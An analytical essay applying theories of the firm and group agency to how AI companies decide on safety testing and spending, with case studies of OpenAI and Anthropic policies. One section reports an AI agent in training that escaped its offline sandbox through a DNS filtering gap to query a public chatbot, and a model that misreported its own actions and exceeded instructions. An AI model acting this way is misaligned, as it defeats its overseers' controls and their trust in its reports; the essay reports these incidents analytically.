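The announcement affects people in the company differently. The head of sales hears from customers who are thinking of switching. The chief executive is about to raise money and worries about looking slow. The head of testing has learned nothing about whether the model is dangerous, but now knows that colleagues will want the results sooner. Everyone's options have changed too, since a delay that would have done little harm last week could now lose the company several contracts.

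Five managers, including the chief executive, discuss how long to test. The chief executive argues for two weeks, and the others argue for three, four, seven and eight.

How long the company tests for depends on how it turns five opinions into one decision:

| Rule for deciding | Weeks of testing |
|---|---|
| The chief executive decides alone | 2 |
| A majority decides | 4 |
| They take the average | 4.8 |
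| Any manager can veto a change to the plan | 8 |

If each manager prefers lengths closer to their own choice, the majority settles on four weeks, because three of the five prefer it to anything shorter and three prefer it to anything longer. This result is consistent, though votes on several connected questions may not be. The managers' beliefs and motives are the same in every row, so we need to know both their opinions and the rule to predict how long the company will test.

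The outcome also changes the conditions under which others decide. If the company releases its model after four weeks, managers at the rival have to decide whether they can risk testing for longer than that. Coleman compared social life to a game in which each player's move changes the situation that the next player faces.

Ylikoski (2021) argues in *Understanding the Coleman boat* that an explanation should answer a question about each link: how the change affected people, how their behaviour changed, and how that behaviour produced the outcome. He also argues that people who aren't individualists can use the diagram, because the actors in it may be companies. A race model fits the diagram, with companies at the lower level. To justify going down to the level of individuals, an individualist has to show that looking inside the company changes the answer. The economics of the firm gives three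 reasons to think it often does.

### Managers who don't own the company

In *Theory of the Firm*, Michael Jensen and William Meckling (1976) objected to describing a firm as if it were a person with intentions. They saw it as a web of contracts between people and compared its behaviour to that of a market, which no one treats as an individual. They mainly studied what happens when the people who run a company own only part of it.

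Suppose that a manager owns a share a of the company, and that some decision would cost the company L but give the manager a private benefit worth B. The manager bears only aL of the loss, so the decision is attractive whenever

B > aL.

A chief executive who owns 2% of a company might skip a set of tests for the prestige of releasing a model first. If the tests would have saved the company $100 million in lawsuits and lost customers, the executive's share of the loss is $2 million. If the prestige is worth $5 million to them, they skip the tests. They would run the tests only if they owned more than 5% of the company.

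The private benefit could also be a clear conscience. The same executive might delay a release, costing the company $100 million, because feeling safer is worth $5 million to them. We can judge from the shareholding how free the executive is to depart from what shareholders want, but to predict the direction, we need to know what the executive cares about.

Investors can anticipate this, so they pay less for the shares or insist on audits, and managers may accept restrictions to reassure them. Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of the cost of this monitoring, the cost of the managers' reassurances, and the loss that remains. Giving shareholders more control would not necessarily make AI safer, because they would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. A manager who served them perfectly would still neglect most of that harm.

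### Rewarding the work that is easy to measure

A company can measure capability work fairly well by test scores, release dates and sales. Safety work is much harder to reward because success often means that nothing happens. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modeled what happens when an employee does both kinds of work but only one affects their pay.

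Here is a small version with invented numbers. An engineer spends x hours a day on capability and y hours on safety. Each hour of either gives the engineer satisfaction worth 6, and each hour on capability also brings a bonus of b. Working has a cost in tiredness of ½(x² + y² + xy), where the term xy means that time spent on one task makes the other more tiring. The engineer chooses x and y to make

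(6 + b)x + 6y − ½(x² + y² + xy)

as large as possible. The solution is x = 4 + 4b/3 and y = 4 − 2b/3, as long as y isn't negative.

| Bonus per hour of capability work | Hours on capability | Hours on safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 |

The engineer cares about safety as much as before, since an hour of safety work still brings satisfaction worth 6, and nobody told the engineer to neglect it. But the bonus has made the other task more attractive, and the engineer has limited energy each day. Everyone at such a company could sincerely worry about safety while hardly anyone worked on it.

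Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who values the unmeasured task enough may do best to pay a flat salary, even though a bonus would produce more of the measured work. The employer can also split the job, so that no bonus draws the people who do the unmeasured work away from it. Creating a separate safety team, such as Superalignment, splits the job in this way. But separation protects only the team's effort, and Superalignment still had to get chips from other people, who had their own targets.

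The result depends on the two tasks competing for the engineer's energy. If safety work made capability work easier, the sign of the xy term would change and a capability bonus would increase both. Some safety work probably does make capability work easier, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, but research on the risks of future systems is less likely to help in this way.

### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

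Executives have the right to make many decisions that they don't know enough to make. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. In their model an executive and a member of staff each try to find out which project is best. The executive succeeds with probability p and the employee with probability q. An executive who knows the answer chooses. If only the employee knows, the executive accepts the employee's recommendation, because the two want sufficiently similar things and a blind choice could be disastrous. The employee therefore has real authority with probability

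(1 − p)q.

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.9, the executive's own judgement settles 20% of decisions and the employee's settles 72%. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough and nothing happens.

The executive can take back control by studying the questions more closely. If p rises to 0.6 and q stays the same, the employee's share falls to 36%. But an employee whose advice the boss will probably override has less reason to work hard. If q then falls to 0.6, the employee decides 24% of questions, and the share of questions that nobody understands doubles to 16%. Aghion and Tirole thought this could make it worthwhile for a boss to interfere less, or even to hand over the formal right to decide.

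In an AI company, the people who test a model may be the only ones who can tell whether some strange behaviour was a fluke or a warning. An executive approves the release, but the wording of the testers' report may determine the decision. Executives rely less on researchers when allocating chips, because they don't have to understand alignment research to know that chips are scarce and that customers will pay for them. That may be why the Superalignment team's expertise gave it so little power over its own budget.

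Real authority can also work against safety. If only the engineers who build a model know how long a proposed safeguard would take to add, they can block it by giving a pessimistic estimate.

### A divided company in the race

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team in their race the same enmity, though they mentioned that it could differ between teams. Enmity can also differ within a team. In an invented example, the leading company is ahead by D = 0.2. The trailing company's chief executive has an enmity of 0.8, and so considers a win by the leader 80% as bad as a disaster. Its researchers, some of whom have friends at the leading company, have an enmity of 0.3. The leader's safety level is D/e, as before.

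| Who decides at the trailing company | Its enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Both, with their goals weighted 70 to 30 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 69% |
| The researchers | 0.3 | 0.67 | 33% |

The trailing company's enmity determines the leader's safety because the danger of being undercut limits how safe the leader can be. Whether the trailing company would gain by undercutting the leader depends on how much it minds losing. The leader's own enmity has no effect, because a leader that wins gets the same payoff whatever it thinks of its rival.

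This assumes that the leader insists on winning. If the trailing company reacts to the leader's choice, a leader facing the chief executive in the top row could instead take every precaution and let its rival win with a safety level just under 0.8. It would prefer this to winning with a safety level of 0.25 if its own enmity were below about 0.69. So the beliefs of the people running the leading company also matter, because they determine whether it wants to race.

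When power is shared, the researchers' effect on safety is smaller than their share of the influence. With 30% of the influence, they move the leader's safety only 14% of the way from the chief executive's figure to their own, and they would need about 73% to move it halfway. This is because safety is proportional to 1/e, which changes slowly when e is high and quickly when it is low.

The leader's choice also depends on what it can see. Suppose the chief executive and the researchers don't compromise. The chief executive gets their way 70% of the time and the researchers 30%, and the leader can't tell in advance which it will be. A leader that considers losing as bad as a disaster can have a certain payoff of 0.25, or it can choose a safety level of 0.67 and have a 30% chance of winning, which is worth only 0.2. It takes the certain payoff, as it would if the researchers had no influence.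 An internal check on a chief executive can make a rival more careful only if the rival knows about the check and believes it works.

Nobody has measured anyone's enmity, so the example only shows that the outcome can depend heavily on who decides. An agreement between the companies might change the outcome as much, though somebody at each company would still have to agree to sign it. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) modeled the same race but had every company promise to give away part of any enormous profits. If both companies pledged half of the prize, and the chief executive valued a donated dollar at 60% of a kept one, the chief executive's effective enmity would fall from 0.8 to 0.5 and the leader's safety would rise from 0.25 to 0.4. That is a larger improvement than giving the researchers 30% of the influence, and it leaves the chief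 executive in charge.

### Can anyone observe the motives?

Motives are hard to observe. Executives have an incentive to describe their decisions flatteringly, and they may not know their own motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says some behaviour comes from biases that people couldn't report even if they wanted to. Asking people for their reasons wouldn't uncover the cause in those cases.

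Weber's approach largely avoids this problem. In his view, sociologists explain actions with a model of a typical person in a given situation, so they don't need to know what each real person was thinking. The three economic mechanisms work this way, because their predictions are based on shareholdings, bonus schemes and access to information, all of which someone could in principle check.

But if anyone with a 2% stake and the same bonus would have made the same decision, this reply explains the decision by the job, regardless of who held it. An economist who prefers structural explanations could then accept all three mechanisms. To claim that Sutskever's withdrawal from OpenAI affected how many chips Superalignment got, an individualist needs evidence about Sutskever in particular. That again requires knowing his motives, which are hard to observe.

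### Arrow's objection

The economist Kenneth Arrow raised a deeper problem in *Methodological Individualism and Social Knowledge* (1994). He considered two companies that sell the same product. Economists can assume that each company chooses how much to produce or that each chooses a price, and the two assumptions lead to very different results. Suppose each unit costs 10 to make and the market price is 100 minus the total quantity sold. If the companies choose quantities, each makes 30 units and the price is 40. If they choose prices, each undercuts the other until the price is 10. The companies want the same thing and are equally rational in both cases. Arrow concluded that "the rules of the game are social" (as Elster quotes him), and that social relations are as much a part of reality as individual behaviour is.

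The sociologist Émile Durkheim had gone further a century earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that social facts are caused by earlier social facts, not by anyone's state of mind. Arrow didn't deny that individuals matter, but he argued that their preferences can't produce an outcome until something else has determined what they are allowed to do and what happens if they do it.

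Elster replies that the rules come from people too. For example, companies' own decisions may determine whether they compete on price or on quantity. An institution consists of people who expect certain things of each other, even if it looks like a single entity to outsiders. Any single rule can plausibly be explained by people's choices, but those people were already following other rules. A board that changes the bonus scheme follows voting procedures that somebody else wrote, and we could trace rules back for a long time without reaching people who had none.

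In practice individualists don't try to. Ylikoski observes that game theory, which they often present as the best example of their method, mostly studies what happens when the rules of a game change, so the rules are among its main explanatory variables. In the example of the five managers, too, changing the rule alone moved the testing period from two weeks to eight.

Arrow's objection therefore seems decisive against explaining safety spending by people alone, which Hodgson already doubted was possible. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that rules have their effects through people and that a good explanation should include how they do so. Ylikoski thinks most opponents of individualism could accept this milder claim, and he wonders whether the name "individualism" is still worth keeping. For AI companies, at least, there is still a real disagreement about how often a different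 person under the same rules would have decided differently.

### Does more detail help with prediction?

A more detailed model can predict worse than a crude one, as Coleman conceded. He gave the example of weather, where current conditions nearby may predict the next few hours better than a theory of how air masses interact. Simple economic indicators may likewise predict better than a model of the whole economy. He added that the advantage of such indicators disappears quickly as they become more remote from what we want to predict.

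The original race model needs one number for the trailing company's enmity. If that company is divided, the model needs three numbers instead: the chief executive's enmity, the researchers' enmity and the balance of influence between them. Suppose we know that the researchers' enmity is 0.3, but only that the chief executive's is between 0.6 and 1 and that the researchers have between 10% and 50% of the influence. The leader's safety could then be anything from 0.22 to 0.44. Someone who ignored the individuals and looked only at how cautious the company had been with its last three models might well make a better guess.

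Changes in individuals can also cancel out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, in which a tenth of the population loses its faith every year and another tenth finds it, so the number of believers stays the same. Likewise, half the staff of an AI company could change their minds about the risks in a year, in both directions, without affecting its safety budget. An observer who followed individual employees would see many of them change their minds and might wrongly expect the company's policy to change.

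But anyone who forecasts from past behaviour assumes that the same people, or similar people, will decide the same way next time. That assumption is least reliable after a boardroom fight, the departure of a research chief or a change in who approves a release. The forecaster then has to estimate, if only roughly, who gained influence and what they want.

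## The case that an organisation can be an agent without being one mind

To predict what a company will do, a forecaster needs to know how it combines its members' views, as well as what each member wants. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit build on this point to argue that some organisations are agents in their own right, because they form judgements and goals, act on them and keep them fairly consistent. They hold that such agents really exist over and above their members, but involve no mysterious extra force, because a group can act only through its members. Their argument starts from a puzzle about voting.

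### Three managers and two questions

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cara run a company that has promised to delay a model if the model has crossed a danger threshold and its safeguards are inadequate.

| | Has it crossed the threshold? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of them holds consistent views, but the majority positions conflict. Most think the model has crossed the threshold and most think the safeguards are inadequate, so by the company's policy it should delay the release, yet only Ada wants to. Without anyone changing their mind, they release the model if they vote on whether to delay, and delay it if they vote on the two conditions and then apply the policy.

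Three people can answer two yes-or-no questions in 64 ways. Voting on the conditions leads to a delay in 16 of them and voting directly on the delay in 10, so the two procedures give different results in 6 cases, or about 9%. If every answer were a coin toss, the share of cases where they differ would approach 25% as the group grew. Real managers' answers aren't coin tosses, so the true frequency could be quite different.

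In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements while meeting three modest requirements: it must accept any consistent set of individual answers, count everyone equally, and settle every question by the same method, looking only at people's answers to that question. Changing how votes are counted therefore won't solve the problem in general, and a company that wants to be consistent has to give up one of these requirements. It can let one person decide, and be as consistent as that person is. Or it can settle the conditions for a decision first and let the decision follow from them, but it may then be committed to something that most of its managers reject.

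That possibility is List and Pettit's main reason for attributing judgements to the group. The possibility looks less artificial when the votes are months apart. Suppose the three managers agree in March that the model has crossed the threshold and announce this to regulators. In May they find the safeguards inadequate. They must then delay the model, take back a public statement or break their policy.

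The procedure is easy to manipulate, though. Ben doesn't want a delay, so he can claim that the model hasn't crossed the threshold. Cara honestly gives the same answer, so they form a majority and the company releases the model. Voting on the conditions therefore works as intended only if people report their real opinions, or if the answers depend on test results that Ben can't easily dispute.

### What a company wants

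An agent also needs goals. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who want different things. Strictly speaking, only these people have goals. They bargain over money and policies, and the terms they settle on become the company's goals. Most of these terms last from year to year, because people treat last year's budget as a precedent and nobody has time to renegotiate everything.

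Cyert and March thought that companies could live with conflicting goals for a long time by leaving them to different departments or attending to them at different times. An AI company might promise its safety researchers a fifth of its chips in the summer, then promise its product teams a fast launch in the autumn. The conflict becomes clear only when both groups ask for the same chips. This is a plausible account of what happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team. But it is a problem for List and Pettit's argument, because a company that makes incompatible promises may not be consistent enough to count as an agent, at least on that subject.

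Cyert and March also argued that companies rely on routines. Staff follow standard procedures rather than working out the best action every time, and when something goes wrong they look for a solution close to the problem. If so, an AI company will spend more on safety after an accident than before one, starting with whatever failed.

### When the group explains more than its members

List and Spiekermann try to reconcile group agency with individualism. They accept that facts about a group rest on facts about its members and the relations between them. A company's policy can't change unless something about its people changes, though the policy can stay the same when the people change.

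Suppose the three managers vote on the conditions and delay the model. We could explain the delay by saying that a majority found each condition met, or by listing each manager's answers. The list describes only one of the 16 combinations of answers that would have led to the delay, while the statement about majorities covers them all. List and Spiekermann would therefore say that the statement about majorities identifies what made the difference.

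How much this helps depends on how close the vote was. In the table, each condition passes by two votes to one, so Ben could have prevented the delay by changing one answer, and it would be strange to leave him out of the explanation. If all three managers had answered yes to both questions, no single person could have changed the result, and naming them would add little. So even when a committee follows the same procedure each time, some of its decisions can need a group-level explanation and others an individual one.

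### Somebody wrote the procedure

Individualists can extend Elster's reply to Arrow by arguing that people write, apply and can change every procedure. Ben and Cara both oppose the delay, and together they outvote Ada. If a majority can change the rules, they can switch to a direct vote and release the model, so the procedure constrains them only as long as they tolerate it.

The reply is right about procedures that are easy to change. But suppose changing this one took six months, the board's consent and a public announcement. Ben and Cara might then accept a delay they both dislike, and their present wishes alone wouldn't explain it. Whoever wrote the rule would still be part of the explanation, but might have left the company years ago.

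Whether a written safety policy matters therefore depends on what it required before anyone knew the answer, and on whether the people who could have bent or rewritten it followed it when they didn't want to. OpenAI and Anthropic both have such policies, and events in 2026 tested them.

### OpenAI's rule for dangerous models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets thresholds for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the highest threshold, Critical, OpenAI has to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

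OpenAI's process is very close to the policy in the invented example. Staff report separately on how capable a model is and how good its safeguards are. An internal committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews both reports, so OpenAI settles the conditions before it makes the decision.

But the committee only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes all the final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk, and can act without waiting for the committee. Company leadership also appoints the committee's chair and, for a year at a time, its members. Changes to the framework go through the same process. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them, but only if the directors choose to step in. On paper, OpenAI avoids inconsistency mostly by letting one person decide, which fits the individualist view,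 though the people who write the two reports may have a good deal of authority in practice.

Under the rule, OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

The Critical threshold first mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI's tests of Astra, a then-unreleased model, suggested that it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level and was pausing any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. Other work on the model continued. OpenAI held back its largest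 planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI thus gave the same two answers as Ben and reached the same conclusion.

The rule probably had some effect. OpenAI had published its framework years before it had such a model, so staff had to ask an inconvenient question and the company had a reason to publish the answer. But OpenAI was also deciding what would count as adequate safeguards when it already had a model that needed them. In 2025 it said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Eleven days after the August warning, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision as future work.

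Altman's own explanation leaves plenty of room for judgement. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as saying "we always said we would take action if we felt" that capabilities were outpacing safety. The promise was an old one, but someone still had to judge whether that was happening.

### The September pause

OpenAI introduced a more specific rule in August. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

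On 20 September an AI agent in training was trying to identify the writer of a blog post. It was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. It first asked for the capital of France as a test, then sent 18 more questions, most of them containing clues from the task. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

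OpenAI then went much further by pausing all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and retested its defences. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised what the agent did.

OpenAI paused after discovering a hole in its security, not a new dangerous capability, so the Preparedness Framework's thresholds don't explain the pause. The reason it gave was that its safety case, the written argument that training was safe enough to continue, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. This looks like the kind of reasoning List and Pettit have in mind, where an organisation that loses a premise has to give up the conclusion, whether or not its members want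 to.

The rule was still unfinished, though. OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases on 28 September, after the pause had begun, and wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify them. Stopping the affected run looks like a routine that people carried out late, but stopping the other runs looks more like a decision, because the people in charge had to judge how far one failure undermined the case for everything else.

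Almost any chief executive might have paused training that week. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Lawmakers and some employees were already pressing AI companies to slow down.

The repairs fit Cyert and March's prediction quite well. OpenAI added two independent layers of blocking, either of which would have prevented the escape, and restricted the addresses that models could look up. The pause fits less well because it also stopped training runs in which nothing had gone wrong.

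### The model that OpenAI kept back

On 28 September OpenAI also abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which wasn't one of the models it had paused. In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to go beyond its instructions without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

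It's less clear what standard OpenAI applied. The Preparedness Framework covers catastrophes, and a model that oversteps while booking a meeting doesn't cause one. OpenAI could still have reached the same decision through the framework, because reliable obedience is one of its grounds for believing that a highly capable model won't cause severe harm, and the model's predecessor was already rated Critical. But Altman treated the matter as an ordinary product decision. He said on television that the model wouldn't have been good for users, according to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

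OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that a model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. It adds that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations and that a board committee may oversee them. This procedure makes it harder for a bad test result to go unnoticed, which matters because, according to the Wall Street Journal, researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. But people still have to decide how much dishonesty is too much, a decision Jain described as a trade-off.

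This trade-off may not have been very hard. The previous model was less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base, so it would lose some time but not all of its work. Even a chief executive with little interest in safety might have preferred waiting to selling customers a model that misreported its own actions. The decision would be better evidence for the power of rules, or of particular people, if OpenAI had badly needed the model.

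### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a stronger promise and then withdrew it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if they advanced faster than its ability to make them safe. From 2024, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose changes to the policy, but the board had to approve them, in consultation with the trust that elects most of the directors. This made the policy harder to change than OpenAI's framework, at least on paper.

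In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that contained no unilateral commitment to pause. The new version separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought every developer should do. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

The individualists' reply is strongest here, because the people with the power to change the rule did so, and as far as outsiders know the rule had never stopped a training run. But they cited competition, which an economist with a race model would have predicted whoever was in charge. List and Pettit could add that agents can change their minds, and that Anthropic did so by revising its policy openly and giving reasons. That is fair, but it makes their view hard to test. If keeping a promise and formally withdrawing it both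 count as the behaviour of a group agent, we learn little about safety spending from knowing that a company is one.

Anthropic's later behaviour is better evidence about the rule itself. In mid-August it said that a pause on its most capable models wouldn't be necessary if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios. By 2 September it had paused some training anyway, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, and in November it announced the six-week delay to its next models. Anthropic therefore slowed down at least twice in the months after it dropped the promise, so the promise wasn't necessary for a pause.

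The comparison is imperfect, because the models of late 2026 were more dangerous than those of 2023 and the public was more alarmed. A commitment could also have mattered in a situation that hasn't yet arisen, where a pause was expensive and the company's leaders didn't want one. Without the commitment, a pause would then depend much more on who the leaders were.

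## Would a different chief executive have chosen differently?

We can't directly measure how much a chief executive affects an AI company's spending on safety, because that would require replacing the chief executive while keeping the company's rivals, money and chips the same. Economists have come closer to this test in other industries by following managers who move between companies and by studying what happens when a leader dies in office. OpenAI and Anthropic offer only a few episodes that resemble such tests.

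### Managers who move and managers who die

In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed just over 500 top managers who had each spent at least three years at two or more large American companies. They predicted each company's policies from its usual behaviour, the year and figures such as its size. Then they checked how much the predictions improved when they also knew which of these managers worked there.

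On average, knowing who the managers were explained about four more percentage points of the variation. The gain was 11 points for acquisitions and 5 for research and development (R&D). Of the policies in the study, R&D is probably the most like safety investment, because a company pays for it now without knowing what it will get. The managers also seemed to differ a lot. Replacing one at the 25th percentile with one at the 75th meant about 0.9 more acquisitions a year, at companies that averaged 0.7.

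A board that has already decided to buy other companies might hire a manager with a reputation for buying them. To check this, Bertrand and Schoar pretended that each manager had joined the second company three years early. The manager's record at the first company predicted almost nothing about the second during those years, but it predicted the second company's policies after the manager actually arrived. So the changes followed the manager's arrival, although the board might still have chosen the manager to make them. Bertrand and Schoar said they weren't trying to estimate what managers cause, because companies don't hire executives at random.

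Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, tried to repeat the study and mostly got weaker results. They then assigned managers at random to companies where the managers had never worked, and the results were generally as strong as with the real data, so the method can't be measuring style very well. The random assignments probably produced strong results because a company's spending often stays high or low for several years, and a variable that marks any such period will seem to explain some of it. The 5 points for R&D are therefore weak evidence of managers' style.

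Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, looked instead at chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to the company's plans. Their summary of an early version, which Small (2011) posted as *Managers Who Lack Style*, describes a sample of 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007. They treated deaths, health problems and, in some of the analysis, ordinary retirements as accidental departures. They found no unusual changes in the companies' growth, investment, debt or profitability after these departures.

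Company policies did change more than usual after other departures, such as those the board had chosen. The changes were larger when the company probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues suggest that chief executives do have styles and that boards consider them when picking a successor. If an AI company's board dismissed its chief executive and safety spending then doubled, the new chief executive might have made every decision, but the board would have caused the change by choosing someone likely to make it.

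*Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023) shows that chief executives can matter, even though the accidental departures might suggest otherwise. The paper covers 449 deaths of American chief executives between 1980 and 2012, of which 152 were sudden. After a sudden death, the company's share price fell by about 1% on average over four days, which was too small to distinguish from no change. But it fell by at least 13% in a tenth of the cases and rose by at least 11% in another tenth. Investors evidently thought that some of these people were very hard to replace and that others were holding the company back.

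Average profitability also barely changed after sudden deaths, but individual companies' results varied unusually widely, and the share price's initial reaction predicted whether they would improve or worsen. Jenter and colleagues found no such spread in performance after deaths that followed an illness, which Fee and colleagues had grouped with sudden deaths.

Founders seem to matter more than other chief executives. Share prices fell by an average of 5.9% when a young founder died suddenly and rose by 7.0% when an old one did. Companies that had recently gone public also lost more than established ones. Altman and Amodei both co-founded the companies they run, so they belong to the group where a change of person has had the largest effects. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos give a theoretical reason to expect large effects at AI companies in particular. Managers in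 a complex environment have to ration their attention, and how they do so magnifies small differences in expertise. A chief executive who used to do safety research might read the test reports that another would leave to the staff.

None of these economists measured safety spending, and share prices are a poor substitute for it. Shareholders might welcome the loss of a chief executive because that person had been spending more on safety than they wanted.

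### Leaders of countries

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Jones and Olken applied the same idea to heads of government. They studied 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, and asked whether economic growth changed afterwards. They left out assassinations, because a failing economy might provoke one.

Growth goes up and down anyway, so they needed to know how large a change was normal. Suppose that a country's yearly growth has a variance of σ², and that we compare its average growth in the T years before a leader's death with the T years after. The difference between the two averages has a variance of

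2σ²/T + 2θ²(1 − ρ).

The first term is ordinary fluctuation. In the second, θ is the growth added by a leader who is one standard deviation better, and ρ is the correlation between successive leaders. If leaders don't matter, θ is zero and only the fluctuation remains.

If a country's growth typically varies by 4 percentage points from year to year, that fluctuation alone gives the difference between average growth in the five years before a leader's death and the five years after it a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. If θ is 1.5 and the new leader resembles the old one no more than anyone else would, the standard deviation rises to 3.3. If successive leaders are very similar, with ρ at 0.8, it rises only to 2.7, and a researcher would need a great many deaths to detect the increase. These inputs are invented except for θ, which Jones and Olken estimated at about 1.5 percentage points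 of growth a year.

The effect came from autocracies and seemed larger where the autocrat faced fewer constraints. In democracies, Jones and Olken found no change in growth after a leader's death. By analogy, a chief executive should matter more where the board is weak or the founders control the votes, as they do at Anthropic. The analogy is loose, because a chief executive can quickly lose customers to a competitor, a pressure autocrats don't usually face.

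ρ matters here because AI companies recruit their leaders from a small group of people who have worked together and read the same things. If a board replaced one of them with another and safety spending stayed the same, competition might have determined the amount, or the two people might have agreed on it. Someone with very different beliefs could still have changed it. So we can't say whether a different chief executive would have chosen differently until we specify who the alternative was.

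### What a fifth of the compute meant

OpenAI's 2023 promise of compute for safety research is the best-documented decision about safety spending at any AI company, though much of the documentation comes from anonymous former staff. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* promised that, over the next four years, a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" would go to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute.

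The amount depends heavily on how one reads the sentence. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, and used 100 units in the following year and twice as much each year after that. A fifth of the stock is 20 units, which spread evenly is 5 units a year, or 5% of the original stock. The company could instead have reserved a fifth of its chips for the whole period, which would supply 20 units every year, or saved most of the 20 units for the end.

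| Share of the company's compute in that year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 20 units in total, 17 of them in the last year | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

The doubling is an assumption, but any fast growth has the same effect. A promise that sounded like a fifth of all OpenAI's compute could have taken little more than 1% of it over four years, or 20 units instead of 300.

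This changes how we should read the reports that the company broke its word. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes the New Yorker's figure of 1–2%, which came from four people who worked on or closely with the team. That figure is a share of the compute OpenAI had at the time, so we can't compare it directly with 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. On an even schedule, OpenAI would have delivered 5% of the 2023 stock in the first year, and for 1–2% of its compute to equal that amount, it would have needed 2.5 to 5 times the 2023 stock in use. Kahn's sources measured the shortfall against the July 2023 stock, but OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, when an even schedule would have delivered only about 4%.

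Given this arithmetic, OpenAI can be excused for a low figure in the first year, but not for failing to tell the team which schedule applied or for repeatedly refusing its requests for more compute. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. That reply doesn't fit a slow schedule, which she could have cited instead. The team's researchers also believed that they got old chips because OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

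OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions in May 2024, but it answered five senators that summer. Their letter, published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to give 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. The senators had misread the promise, leaving out the words "secured to date". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep it "over multiple years", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) paraphrased him. Altman wrote at about the same time that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*.

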